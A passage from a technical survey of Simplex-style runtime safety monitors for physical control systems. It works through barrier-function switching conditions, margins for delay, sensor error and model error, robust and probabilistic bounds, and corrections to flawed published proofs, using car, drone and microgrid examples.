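This test helps when the untrusted controller passes close to an obstacle and is already moving away. It doesn't help with the car, where dh/dt = −v(1 + a/5) is never positive while the car approaches the wall and brakes no harder than the fallback would. The theorem behind the test also assumes that the monitor checks the plant continuously, so it permits margins of zero. A monitor that checks ten times a second has to add to its margin the amount h can fall between checks. Multiplying the present rate by the period slightly underestimates this fall. At full throttle and 20 m/s, the product is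 3.2 metres, but the true fall is 2.4 centimetres larger because the car speeds up between checks.

The margin can also be expressed as a time. In *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026), the fallback takes over when the time the plant is guaranteed to stay safe is at most one sampling interval. For the car at 20 m/s with h = 10, the guaranteed time is 0.31 seconds, so the untrusted controller may act for three more periods of 0.1 seconds. The design assumes that switching takes no time.

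### The safety theorem

The monitor looks only one period ahead, yet the guarantee has no time limit. Yang and colleagues prove this by induction over the control periods. Suppose the plant starts in a recoverable state, and suppose that at every decision the monitor lets the untrusted controller act only if

- no state that the plant can reach during the coming period breaks a safety rule, and
- every state that the plant can be in at the end of the period is recoverable.

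In all other cases the fallback acts. The theorem states that the plant then never breaks a rule.

The proof shows by induction that the plant is in a recoverable state at every decision and stays within the rules between decisions. The state at the first decision is recoverable by assumption. If the state is recoverable at the start of a period and the untrusted controller acts, the two conditions directly imply that the plant stays within the rules during the period and ends it in a recoverable state.

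If the fallback acts, the plant stays within the rules by the definition of a recoverable state. The state at the end of the period is also recoverable, because the fallback could continue along the same safe path. (This requires a fallback whose input depends only on the present state, or one that keeps its memory.) Whichever controller acts, the next period starts in a recoverable state, so the same argument applies to it and to every later period.

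The proof assumes that the monitor has access to the plant's state and that its prediction includes everything the plant could do. It also assumes that the input stays constant during the period and that the decision and the switch take no time. Yang and colleagues add that the hardware must be reliable, because Simplex is not designed to tolerate hardware failures. The monitor must also test every input that the untrusted controller sends to the plant, including the first one after the return condition is met and that controller regains control.

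The proof still holds if the monitor switches more often than necessary, so designers can replace the exact sets of reachable states with estimates, as long as the estimates never cause the monitor to miss a necessary switch. A barrier function h gives one such estimate. If h stays at or above zero throughout the period, the plant violates no rule and is recoverable at the end. This condition is stricter than the theorem's, which allows h to fall below zero during the period if the plant violates no rule and ends the period in a recoverable state.

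### Computing the reachable states

Yang and colleagues apply the theorem almost literally. Their monitor recomputes the reachable states in each period and must finish before the period ends. They cite an existing algorithm that has handled plants with up to 30 dimensions at run time. For plants too complex for this, the designer can divide the states and inputs into regions in advance and store each region's reachable set in a table.

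One example is a water tank whose level must stay between 0 and 11. The fallback has three modes. The level rises by 1 per unit of time with the pump on, falls by 0.1 through a leak with the pump off, and drops quickly with the valve open. Each mode has its own equation of motion and therefore its own barrier function. Together, the functions prove that the fallback can recover from any level between 0.0384 and 10.9709, which is nearly the whole permitted range. Finding the functions took 1.1 seconds, and checking them with the solver Z3 took another 0.2.

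At run time the monitor multiplies the proposed filling rate by the period and adds the result to the level. With a period of 0.5 and a proposed rate of 2, it switches once the level exceeds 9.97. This check omits the additional full unit of water that pours in while the pump shuts down, which the fallback's model includes. If the untrusted controller uses the same pump, and the fallback takes over at a level of 10.5 and turns the pump off, the level ends at 11.5. The designer has to include any change the handover makes to the state before calling that state recoverable.

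In the other example, a car has to stop at or before a stop sign at position 11.3. The car accelerates at 1, and the fallback controller brakes at 0.5. To obtain a usable barrier certificate, Yang and colleagues had to place the sign 1.3 units closer to the car than it was. A search of offsets between 0 and 2 found no smaller one that worked. The untrusted controller loses those 1.3 units on every approach, in addition to the distance that the monitor reserves for one control period.

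### The Barrier-based Simplex condition

Damare and colleagues avoid computing reachable sets. Their method, Barrier-based Simplex, derives a formula from the barrier function h, and the monitor only has to evaluate that formula. The method works for any barrier function with enough derivatives, regardless of how the designer found it.

The derivation starts with a prediction. Let T be the control period, and let hᵢ(x, u) be the i-th time derivative of h in state x when the plant receives input u. The chain rule gives these derivatives from the formula for h and the plant's equations of motion. The Taylor polynomial of degree n then predicts h after t seconds:

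ĥ(x, u, t) = h(x) + h₁t + h₂t²/2 + … + hₙtⁿ/n!

For the car moving towards the wall, h₁ = −v(1 + a/5) and h₂ = −a(1 + a/5). All higher derivatives are zero while the acceleration is constant, so a degree-two polynomial is exact.

For most plants the prediction has an error. By Taylor's theorem, the error at the end of the period equals the next derivative, hₙ₊₁, at some unknown moment within the period, times Tⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!. Since nobody knows the moment, the designer takes the worst case over an admissible region:

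λ(u) = largest value of |hₙ₊₁(x, u)| in the region × Tⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!

The admissible region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every state variable. If the plant stays inside the box, h at the end of the period is at least ĥ(x, u, T) − λ(u).

If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the proposed input is full throttle, a polynomial of degree one predicts that h will fall by 3.2 metres, and λ is 0.024 metres. The monitor therefore switches at h ≤ 3.224 metres, as the full calculation requires. If the proposed input is braking at 2 m/s², the predicted fall is 1.2 metres and λ is 0.006 metres, so the monitor switches at 1.206 metres instead of the required 1.194. This threshold is 1.2 centimetres too cautious because adding λ assumes that the second derivative increases the fall, while here it reduces it. With a polynomial of degree two, λ is zero and the threshold is 1.194 metres.

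The bound λ is valid only if the plant stays in the box throughout the period. The designer therefore finds the fastest rate at which each state variable can rise or fall anywhere in the box under the input u, and multiplies it by T. Moving each side of the box inwards by the resulting distance gives the restricted admissible region. A plant that starts inside this smaller box cannot leave the larger one within a period.

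The complete condition is to switch to the fallback if

ĥ(x, u, T) − λ(u) ≤ 0, or x lies outside the restricted admissible region.

Wintz and Sanfelice criticise this condition as too conservative, because it depends on the extreme rates over the entire box. For example, suppose the car's box contains gaps from 0 to 200 metres and speeds from 0 to 40 m/s. At 40 m/s the gap shrinks by four metres in a tenth of a second, so the restricted region starts at a gap of four metres. The monitor then switches whenever the car is less than four metres from the wall, even at walking pace. The designer can easily fix this by extending the box to a gap of −4 metres, because the box only has to make the error bound valid and h already rules out negative gaps. But λ remains a worst case over the whole box, and it can be very loose for a plant whose state changes much faster in one corner of the box than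 elsewhere.

Wintz and Sanfelice also object that the method considers only rectangular constraints. This is true of the box, but the boundary of h can have any shape.

### An error in the proof, and its repair

The condition tests the prediction only at the end of the period, but the theorem requires the plant to be safe throughout the period. The condition could therefore miss a violation in which h drops below zero and recovers before the end.

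Damare and colleagues try to rule this out. They correctly note that λ(u) bounds the prediction error at every moment t of the period, so h at time t is at least ĥ(x, u, t) − λ(u). They then use ĥ(x, u, T) − λ(u), which is based on the prediction for the end of the period, as a lower bound for the whole period. This holds only if the prediction is never lower at an earlier moment.

A drone shows that the condition can fail. Let s be its horizontal position and y its height, both in metres, and suppose that it can change its velocity at once. It must not touch a mound whose surface has the height 1 − s². The height above the surface, h = y − 1 + s², is a barrier function if the fallback stops the forward motion and climbs, because that raises h everywhere. The drone is at s = −1 and y = 0.5, so h = 0.5. The untrusted controller proposes level flight at 20 m/s towards the mound for a period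 of 0.1 seconds. The derivatives are h₁ = −40 and h₂ = 800, and all higher ones are zero. With degree two the prediction is exact, λ is zero, and

ĥ(x, u, 0.1) = 0.5 − 4 + 4 = 0.5.

The monitor computes the same value of h at the end as at the start and lets the input through. The restricted-region test also passes with a box that extends 10 metres in every direction. But after 0.05 seconds h is −0.5, so the drone is half a metre inside the mound.

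The repair is to use the lowest prediction in the period. The monitor switches if

min ĥ(x, u, t) over 0 ≤ t ≤ T is at most λ(u), or x lies outside the restricted admissible region.

If neither is true, h stays above zero throughout the period, and the safety theorem applies. For the drone, the minimum is −0.5, so the monitor switches. The extra computation is small because a polynomial reaches its minimum on an interval either at an end or where its slope is zero, and the slope of a degree-four polynomial is a cubic, which has at most three zeros. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) similarly takes the minimum of the safety function along the predicted path and adds a separate condition for the path's end.

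The published condition is correct for a prediction of degree one. If M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative in the box, h after t seconds is at least h(x) + h₁t − Mt²/2. This lower bound curves downwards, so it is smallest at the start or the end of the period. At the start, h is non-negative because the state is recoverable, and the published condition checks the bound at the end. The error therefore matters only for predictions of degree two or higher.

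Within a control period, h can fall at most MT²/8 below the smaller of its values at the two ends, so halving the period cuts the largest possible dip to a quarter. For the drone, this bound is 800 × 0.01/8 = 1 metre, which is the dip that actually occurs.

For the car at 20 m/s, checking h at the end of the period is enough. While the car moves towards the wall, dh/dt = −v(1 + a/5), which is negative under any input gentler than full braking, so h is lowest at the end. The only exception is a car that stops and reverses within the same tenth of a second. If it accelerates backwards at 3 m/s², it could overrun the wall by about two millimetres and still pass the end check.

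The journal version, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, appeared in 2025. According to its abstract, it extends the architecture to plants with several modes and to plants whose equations engineers know only approximately. The November 2024 note to the revised manuscript also lists a combination of the two and new experiments. Neither the abstract nor the note mentions a change to the end-of-period check. According to Stony Brook University's *Ph.D. Proposal Defense*, a notice of Damare's doctoral proposal, the definition of the switching condition did have to change, but because of the error of an approximate model. Implementers of the journal version would therefore need to check whether its formula uses the lowest predicted value or only the last one.

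Other designs also leave gaps between the moments they check. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a simulated recovery can be safe at every sampled point and still leave the constraint set between two of them. They consider sampling good enough for most practical purposes and suggest finer time steps or a slightly smaller constraint set where it is not. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* selects among its verified fallbacks by the sign of their barrier values at each sampling instant. Its proof compares one instant with the next, so a designer would have to bound the motion between instants separately.

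### The microgrid study

Damare and colleagues tested Barrier-based Simplex on a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A microgrid is a small power network that can run with or without the main grid. The untrusted controller is a neural network that regulates the output voltage of the solar panels' inverter. The safety rule requires one component of that voltage to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The fallback is a droop controller, a traditional type that adjusts voltage in proportion to the load's demand for reactive power.

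The simulator, RTDS, models power systems in real time with high fidelity. Each run lasted ten seconds, and every 3.2 milliseconds the monitor decided whether to switch. The tests covered three configurations: the solar panels alone, connected to the main grid; the panels and the diesel generator, off the grid; and all three sources, off the grid. The barrier functions for these configurations are polynomials with 41, 67 and 92 terms. The monitor runs inside the simulator as a small component written in C.

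**Performance of the neural controller.** The network has four hidden layers of 128 units. It was trained by reinforcement learning on a million simulated one-step transitions, which took about two hours. The reward was 100 when the voltage was within one volt of the target, and otherwise a penalty that grew with the square of the deviation. An input that would have triggered the switching condition incurred a penalty of 1,000, so the safety monitor that later supervised the controller also influenced its training.

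Damare and colleagues then ran the network and the fallback from the same 100 initial states in each configuration. The table gives the average time until the voltage came within one volt of the target, and the average deviation after that.

| Configuration | Neural controller: time (ms) | Fallback: time (ms) | Neural controller: deviation (V) | Fallback: deviation (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, on the grid | 67.5 | 102.3 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
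| Solar panels and diesel, off the grid | 76.8 | 108.8 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| All three sources, off the grid | 81.1 | 115.7 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

The neural controller was about a third faster and held the voltage roughly four times as closely. The monitor never switched during these runs, so it did not reduce performance. From initial states outside the training range, the network still reached the target every time in the configurations with one and two sources, but it took 108.7 milliseconds with one source and 118.2 with two. These times are slightly longer than the fallback's from ordinary initial states. Much of the network's speed advantage may therefore depend on starting within the training range.

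The network also kept working when the microgrid changed. When the diesel generator dropped out during a run, alone or together with the battery, the voltage fell by little more than 0.1% and stayed near the target. A network trained on the solar panels alone also worked with the diesel generator attached, but its average deviation was 4.7 times as large as in the configuration it was trained on. A network trained with both sources and tested on the panels alone had an average deviation 2.4 times as large as in its training configuration.

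To test how early the monitor switches, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. They used the configuration with solar panels alone, a Taylor polynomial of degree four, and 100 initial voltages within 1% of the target. The monitor switched after 127.4 control periods on average, at 492.1 volts. Without the monitor, the voltage exceeded the limit after 130.2 periods, so the monitor acted 2.8 periods, or about nine milliseconds, before the violation.

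Even a perfect monitor would have had to switch at least one period before the violation, because it cannot act between decisions. At most 1.8 of the 2.8 periods were therefore avoidable, which is a good result for a bound that takes the worst case over a whole box. The 2.8 figure comes from one simple controller in one configuration, and a controller that changed its input abruptly might give a different one. The journal version, which adds a complex model of a real microgrid, also reports switches only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred.

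The proofs rely on a simplified MATLAB model whose voltages differed from the simulator's. Over 100 runs in this configuration, the average difference was 0.04% and the largest was 0.08%, or about 0.4 volts. The monitor switched 2.3 volts below the limit, a margin several times the largest difference, but this version of the condition doesn't guarantee such a margin. The error in the proof also applies here because the prediction is degree four. For the same second derivative, though, any dip would be about a thousand times smaller with the 3.2-millisecond period used here than with a period of a tenth of a second. No violation occurred in the tests.

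**Adversarial inputs.** A neural controller can behave well in one state and fail in another that is almost identical. Damare and colleagues searched for such failures with an attack that uses the network's gradients to find small state changes that lead to bad inputs. From 100,000 initial states in each of three configurations, the attack found eight, six and five states from which the network produced an input that the monitor had to stop. In simulation, all 19 led to a voltage violation when the network acted alone, and none did with the monitor in place. The fallback then kept control for 7 to 19 periods on average, depending on the return condition.

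These attacks made the network produce a bad control input while the monitor still received the plant's true state. The safety theorem covers this case because it allows any input from the untrusted controller. The experiment did not test attacks that falsify the monitor's measurements, which violate one of the theorem's assumptions.

**Retraining.** The design also includes a module that retrains the network while the fallback is in control. It adds the input that triggered the switch, together with its penalty, to the original training data. It then collects more examples, either from the fallback's inputs and their observed effects or by computing what the network would have done and simulating the result for one period. Both methods worked about equally well, but learning from the fallback takes less computation because it needs no simulation.

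Damare and colleagues started the network from each adversarial state in turn, retraining it each time. It learned more when the fallback stayed in control longer. With the most permissive return condition, the fallback acted for a total of 40 to 56 periods, depending on the configuration, and the retrained networks still failed from some of these states. With stricter return conditions, it acted for 70 to 128 periods, and the networks no longer failed from any of them. The networks also became slightly better at their normal task. With the solar panels alone, the time to reach the target fell from 67.5 to 60.4 milliseconds.

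The final test used the same adversarial states as the retraining. It shows that the network no longer makes those mistakes, but a new attack might find others. On a laptop, retraining finished on average 0.285 milliseconds after the return condition was met, which is less than a tenth of a control period.

**Network delay.** The simulator could not run a neural network of this size, so the network ran on a computer off campus. Sending it the state and receiving its answer took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the control period, so every input arrived one period late. The guarantee still held because the monitor was next to the simulated plant and tested each late input against the current state. The delay reduced only the network's performance, which was still better than the fallback's.

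## Adding margin for delay, sensor error and an inaccurate model

The safety theorem assumes that the monitor knows the exact state, that a switch takes effect at once, and that the plant moves under the fallback as the model predicts. Real plants meet none of these assumptions exactly. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. One remedy is to use a model that bounds the deviation. The designer can then turn each bound into a margin, and these margins differ in size, as the car example shows.

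### What each error costs the car

At 20 m/s and with a control period of 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to switch at h ≤ 3.22 m if the untrusted controller may use full throttle. Suppose that the braking command takes another 0.1 seconds to reach the brakes. The car may then accelerate for 0.2 seconds before it starts to brake, and h falls by

1.6 × (20 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2²/2) = 6.50 metres.

The delay has doubled the threshold. The monitor can reverse part of this increase because it has already let through the input that acts during the delay. If that input keeps the speed constant, h falls by 2 metres during the delay instead of 3.27.

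Next, suppose the sensors can overstate the gap by 0.5 metres and understate the speed by 0.2 m/s. A car measured at 20 m/s may be travelling at 20.2 m/s, and it then needs 40.8 metres to stop instead of 40. Together the two errors make h look 1.30 metres larger than it is. (The higher speed also makes h fall 6 centimetres further before the brakes act.)

Finally, suppose the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. The stopping distance rises from v²/10 to v²/8, which is 50 metres at 20 m/s. This single error costs 10 metres, more than all the other margins together. The table gives the margins in metres at three speeds:

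| Reason for the margin | 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control period of 0.1 s | 1.62 | 3.22 | 4.82 |
| Another 0.1 s of delay | 1.67 | 3.27 | 4.87 |
| Sensor errors of 0.5 m and 0.2 m/s | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| Brakes at 4 instead of 5 m/s² | 2.50 | 10.00 | 22.50 |

Accuracy matters most in the model of the fallback. A delay of a tenth of a second adds only the distance covered in that time, but weak brakes lengthen the whole stop, which takes four seconds or more. At 20 m/s, brakes that are 7.5% weaker than the model assumes add as much stopping distance as the extra delay. Spending money on measuring the brakes on a wet road may therefore improve safety more than spending it on a faster computer. Delay matters relatively more at 10 m/s, because the distance added by weak brakes grows with the square of the speed, while the distance added by delay grows only in proportion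 to it.

A designer who can't rule out weak brakes has to allow for them in the barrier function, which becomes h = d − v²/8. This also increases the other margins, because h now falls by 1.75 metres instead of 1.6 for every metre driven at full throttle. With all four errors included, the monitor switches at a gap of 58.7 metres at 20 m/s. It could switch at 47.9 metres with strong brakes, and at 40 metres with no errors.

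### Inputs held between decisions

A digital controller computes an input and holds it until the next update, but most barrier conditions assume that the input changes continuously. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) derives margins for this difference. One margin, valid in every state, is proportional to e^(cT) − 1, where T is the control period and c is a constant of the plant. It grows almost linearly with T when T is short and exponentially when T is long. A margin that varies with the state can be smaller, just as the car's margin shrinks when it slows down.

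Shortening the sampling period greatly reduces the margin only if the period accounts for most of it. In a numerical example in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023), sampling every 0.01 seconds instead of every 0.1 lowers the margin only from 34.8 to 32.0. The margin also covers a disturbance, which probably accounts for most of it.

The plant must also stay safe between samples. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) predicts h for the end of the period and requires

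h(x(T)) ≥ h(x(0)) − γ(h(x(0))) + δ.

The function γ limits how much of its reserve the plant may use in one period, and the constant δ covers what can happen between samples. Using both is another way to fix the end-of-period check in Barrier-based Simplex, besides taking the lowest predicted value. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead accepts a small violation. It proves that if the error from holding inputs is small enough, a set slightly larger than the intended one is forward invariant. A designer who cannot accept the violation can place the intended boundary further inside the region the safety rules allow.

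The fallback usually runs on a digital computer too, so its safe set may be smaller than a continuous-time proof implies. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) therefore defines the safe set with a fallback whose input changes only at the sampling times. Sampling can affect a feedback fallback, though not constant braking. For example, the fallback u = −x₁ − x₂ brings the sliding mass from the earlier example to rest if the input changes continuously, but the mass never settles if the computer updates the input only every two seconds.

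### Errors in the measured state

The car's sensor margin is easy to calculate because its fallback brakes equally hard whatever the sensors report. With a correcting filter, an error in the estimated state also distorts the predicted effect of each input. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues compute the rate of change of h at the estimated state and subtract a + b‖u‖ before testing the result. Both a and b are proportional to the largest possible estimation error. The b term grows with the size of the input u because the same state error distorts the predicted effect of a larger input more.

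They tested this on a Segway that had to stay less than two metres from its starting point. A camera estimated its position, and they used motion-capture data to set the error bound at 0.4 metres. The user drove it forward at 1 m/s. With the standard filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, which ran 250 times a second, both the estimated and real positions stayed within the limit. The guarantee was weaker than the theorem's, because the constants behind a and b came partly from the steepest slope found at sampled states in simulation, and the slope could be steeper between samples.

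A fallback that uses feedback also acts on an inaccurate estimate of the state. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) treats the resulting error in the input as a disturbance. The disturbance is at most the product of the estimation error, the steepest slope of the fallback's control law and the strength with which the input acts on the plant. For the sliding mass, the slope is √2, so an estimation error of 0.05 disturbs the acceleration by at most 0.07. If the fallback can keep the plant in its backup set despite any disturbance up to that size, it can do so using the estimated state. A fallback that reacts more strongly may resist outside disturbances better, but it also amplifies sensor errors.

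All of these margins require a known bound on the error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) constructs a robust safe controller without knowing how large the error is and demonstrates it in simulations. Setting the threshold that a switching monitor compares with h still requires a figure for the error.

### The robust barrier condition

Wind, slopes and unmodelled friction change the plant's motion directly. Let the true motion be

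dx/dt = f(x, u) + w,

where f is the model and w is an unknown disturbance whose size never exceeds ξ. The effect of w on h depends on how steeply h changes with the state. The Lipschitz constant L of h is the smallest number for which |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two states x and y in the region considered. A disturbance of size ξ can therefore lower the rate of change of h by at most Lξ.

Without disturbances, correcting filters usually require dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, but not at all on the boundary itself. The robust barrier condition adds the worst effect of the disturbance:

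∇h · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h) + Lξ.

If the modelled rate satisfies this stricter condition, the true rate satisfies the original condition for any disturbance within its bound. For a switching monitor, the fallback has to meet the stricter condition at h = 0, where the modelled rate must be at least Lξ.

The car's original barrier function fails this test. Suppose that the road may slope downhill by 5%, which reduces the braking by about 0.5 m/s². Under the model, braking keeps h = d − v²/10 exactly constant, so any slope makes it fall. The function h = d − v²/9, which assumes braking of 4.5 m/s², leaves room for the slope. With the modelled braking of 5 m/s², it rises at

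−v + (2v/9) × 5 = v/9,

and the slope can take away at most (2v/9) × 0.5, which is also v/9. The condition therefore holds with nothing to spare, and the car needs 44.4 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

This calculation uses the slope of h at the car's present speed. A single constant L for all speeds up to 20 m/s would be 4.44, counting only how h changes with speed because the disturbance acts only on the acceleration. h would then have to rise at 2.22 metres per second at every speed, but at 5 m/s the brakes achieve only 0.56, so the test would reject a valid barrier function. Designers can avoid this by multiplying ξ by the size of the gradient at the current state instead of by L.

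### Simulating the fallback with room for error

When h has no known formula, a monitor can simulate the fallback controller from the current state and check that the path breaks no rule and ends in the backup set. Functions built this way are called backup barrier functions. They depend heavily on an accurate model, because an error can grow along the simulated path.

van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, surround the simulated path with a tube that must contain the real one. After τ seconds its radius is

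δ(τ) = (ξ/K)(e^(Kτ) − 1),

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the plant's motion under the fallback, which limits how fast two nearby states can move apart. The whole tube must obey the safety rules, and its end must fit inside the backup set. A longer simulation at first makes the safe set larger, because the fallback has more time to reach the backup set. Beyond some length the safe set shrinks again, because the end of the tube becomes too wide to fit.

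The bound covers a broad class of plants and can be very loose for a particular one. For the braking car, K is 1 per second. With a disturbance of 0.5 m/s², the tube has a radius of 27 metres after four seconds, although the disturbance can shift the car by at most 0.5 × 4²/2 = 4 metres in that time. For the car's sensor errors, the comparable estimation-error bound in van Wijk and colleagues' 2026 paper would give 29 metres instead of 1.3. They warn that their bound may be impractical for some systems. Designers should therefore solve the fallback's motion by hand when they can.

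If the fallback pulls nearby paths together at a rate k, the tube's radius never exceeds ξ/k, however long the simulation. Van Wijk and colleagues used this in a simulation of a spacecraft that must not rotate faster than one radian per second. Under a varying disturbance, the spacecraft exceeded the limit several times with the standard filter but stayed within it with the robust one.

However, as with the sliding mass, the published numbers violate an assumption of the proof. Cancelling the largest permitted disturbance, 0.1 rad/s², takes a torque of 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 newton metres about each of the two heavier axes, but the actuators deliver at most 1 newton metre per axis. The fallback therefore cannot hold its backup set against every permitted disturbance, and the safe run is evidence only for the disturbance it used.

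The robust filter can also find no input that meets all its conditions, in which case the fallback takes over until such an input exists again. A correcting filter of this kind therefore contains a switching monitor, and its guarantee depends on a fallback that can handle the full disturbance.

### Learning the error during operation

Preparing for the worst disturbance at all times wastes performance when the actual disturbance is mild or steady. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, estimate it from the difference between the measured and the predicted motion. They include the estimate in the simulation of the fallback, so the margin only has to cover the remaining error. For a simple estimator with gain λ, this error after t seconds is at most

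e^(−λt) ξ + (r/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)),

where r is the fastest rate at which the disturbance can change. In their first example ξ is 0.08 and r is 0.016 per second. With a gain of 2 per second, the bound would fall to about 0.009 within two seconds. The margin must also allow for changes in the disturbance during the simulated recovery, because the estimate cannot be updated with future measurements.

In that example, an untrusted controller kept accelerating a mass towards a boundary. The standard filter let the mass cross. The worst-case filter and the one with the estimator both stopped it, but the one with the estimator allowed higher speeds. In a second simulation, a drone lost contact with its operator and its thrust command dropped to zero. The filter kept the drone off the ground by estimating the changing wind. The estimator relies on the exact state, so sensor errors need a separate margin.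 A sudden gust could also exceed the bound on the wind's rate of change.

Some errors, such as a wrong mass, scale the effect of the input instead of adding a disturbance. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) starts with a permitted range for each unknown parameter. An estimator narrows these ranges during operation and supplies a proven bound on each remaining error. The filter then accepts only inputs that are safe for every parameter value within those bounds. In simulation, a drone had to approach a goal without coming too close to a wall or the ground. Six parameters were uncertain, and the drone was about 59% heavier than in the model. A filter that treated the model as exact intervened too late and let the drone drop below its minimum height, while the adaptive filter kept it within all the limits.

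This fallback must be able to keep the plant inside its backup set for every parameter value in the initial ranges. Learning therefore lets the plant operate closer to its limits, but it cannot make up for a fallback that is too weak for the worst case. The bounds also shrink only when the measurements contain information about the parameter. Cruising on a wet motorway gives no information about a car's brakes until the car uses them, so the most restrictive margin in the table is also one of the hardest to reduce by learning.

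Fallbacks that correct their own model are older than these filters. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019) lists several Simplex designs of this kind. In L1-Simplex, the fallback estimates and compensates for errors in a linear model, and RSimplex extends this to nonlinear errors. Net-Simplex handles bounded network delays by making the set of recoverable states depend on the delay.

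Neural networks can learn model errors of unknown form. *Neural Barriers* (2026) trains a network to predict the difference between modelled and measured motion, and reports physical experiments in wind. A robust filter designed for the worst case stayed much further from the obstacles than the learned filter. An adaptive filter violated the safety rule when the dynamics changed drastically. The learned filter, whose network was trained beforehand, kept the system safe throughout. These experiments are stronger evidence of practical value than simulations, but a network's past accuracy does not bound its error in wind conditions it was not trained or tested on.

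### Probabilistic bounds

Some sensor errors have no upper bound, so no margin can cover all of them. If the error in the car's measured gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, about one reading in 44 overstates the gap by more than 0.5 metres. At ten readings a second, this happens every four or five seconds on average. A larger margin would be exceeded less often, but the designer can still only limit the probability of a violation over a finite time, because even a tiny risk per period adds up if the plant runs for ever.

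Zhong and colleagues built a switching monitor on this principle. They divide the permitted states into small cells and compute, for each cell and each number of remaining periods, the lowest achievable probability of breaking the rule. The fallback always chooses the input that achieves this minimum. At run time, the monitor multiplies together the probabilities of not breaking the rule in each period so far. It then multiplies the result by the probability of not breaking the rule in the rest of the run if the monitor accepts the proposed input now and uses the fallback afterwards. It accepts the input if the product is at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is the tolerated risk for the whole run.

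Two plants were simulated a million times each. In the first, a heater had to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C for six hours, and the untrusted controller never turned it on. In the second, a traffic light had to keep the density of cars on a road below a limit for 13.6 hours, while the untrusted controller switched between green and red at every step.

| | Room temperature | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
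| Tolerated risk ρ | 1% | 0.05% |
| Safe runs, untrusted controller alone | 0% | 0% |
| Safe runs with the monitor | 99.02% | 99.958% |
| Safe runs, fallback alone | 99.18% | 99.989% |
| Untrusted inputs accepted | 19.1% | 8.5% |
| Time per decision (microseconds) | 33 | 32 |

Both plants stayed within the tolerated risk, and the monitor used most of it. But the theorem that should guarantee this limit is wrong, because the monitor can use the same allowance twice. Suppose the tolerated risk ρ is 1% and the first untrusted input carries an immediate risk of 0.5%. If the plant survives, it is equally likely to be in a good state, where the fallback is perfectly safe, or a bad state, where even the fallback fails 1% of the time. The total risk of applying the input and then switching to the fallback is 0.9975%, so the monitor accepts the input. In the good state it then accepts another input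 with a risk of 0.5%, because 0.995 × 0.995 is just over 0.99. But the first input was within the limit only because the safety of the good state offset the danger of the bad one. The total risk is now 0.5% + 0.4975 × 0.5% + 0.4975 × 1%, or about 1.25%.

The proof does not account for this because it assumes that the acceptance test holds along every path, including those where the monitor has rejected the untrusted input. One repair is to carry forward only the unused risk. After each decision, the risk allowed in the new state is the fallback's risk there plus any allowance left over from that decision. In the example, 0.0025% is left over, so the monitor rejects the second input and the total risk stays below 1%.

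Even with this repair, the bound applies to the model with cells, so a complete proof has to add the error from dividing the states into cells. The designer also has to judge the tolerated risk over the plant's whole life. A risk of 1% in six hours means a room controlled around the clock could leave its temperature range about once every 25 days. That may be acceptable for a heater, but the same risk of hitting the wall would be unacceptable for a car.

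## Checking a recovery plan at run time when the fallback has not been verified

Nobody may be able to find a formula for h if the plant has dozens of states or the fallback solves an optimisation problem in every period. The monitor can instead simulate the recovery, as the F-16's ground-avoidance system and the filters with backup barrier functions do. Before it accepts an input, it simulates the fallback from the state predicted for the end of the period and checks that the path breaks no rule and ends in the backup set.

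### The implicit safe set

Let C be the constraint set and B the backup set, and let φ(τ, x) be the state that the plant reaches τ seconds after the fallback takes over in state x. For a simulation of length T, the implicit safe set contains every state x for which

φ(τ, x) is in C for all τ from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) is in B.

The set is called implicit because it usually has no formula. The monitor can only test one state at a time by simulating from it. The simulation also supplies a value for h. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define it as the smallest margin along the path:

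h(x) = min{ h_B(φ(T, x)), lowest value of h_C(φ(τ, x)) for 0 ≤ τ ≤ T },

where h_C and h_B are functions that are non-negative exactly on C and B.

The designer has to prove only that B lies inside C and that the fallback keeps the system in B once it is there. The implicit safe set is then forward invariant under the fallback, because after the fallback has run for s seconds from a state in the set, the rest of the simulated path is still safe, and the s seconds that a new simulation adds at the end stay inside B.

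For the car approaching the wall, B can be the set of states in which the car has stopped without passing the wall. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², so with a four-second simulation the monitor can certify speeds up to 20 m/s. With a two-second simulation it rejects every speed above 10 m/s, however far away the wall is, because the car is still moving when the simulation ends. The designer can simulate for longer or enlarge B. If B also contains every state in which the car is moving at up to 10 m/s with enough room to stop, two seconds are enough for a car at 20 m/s.

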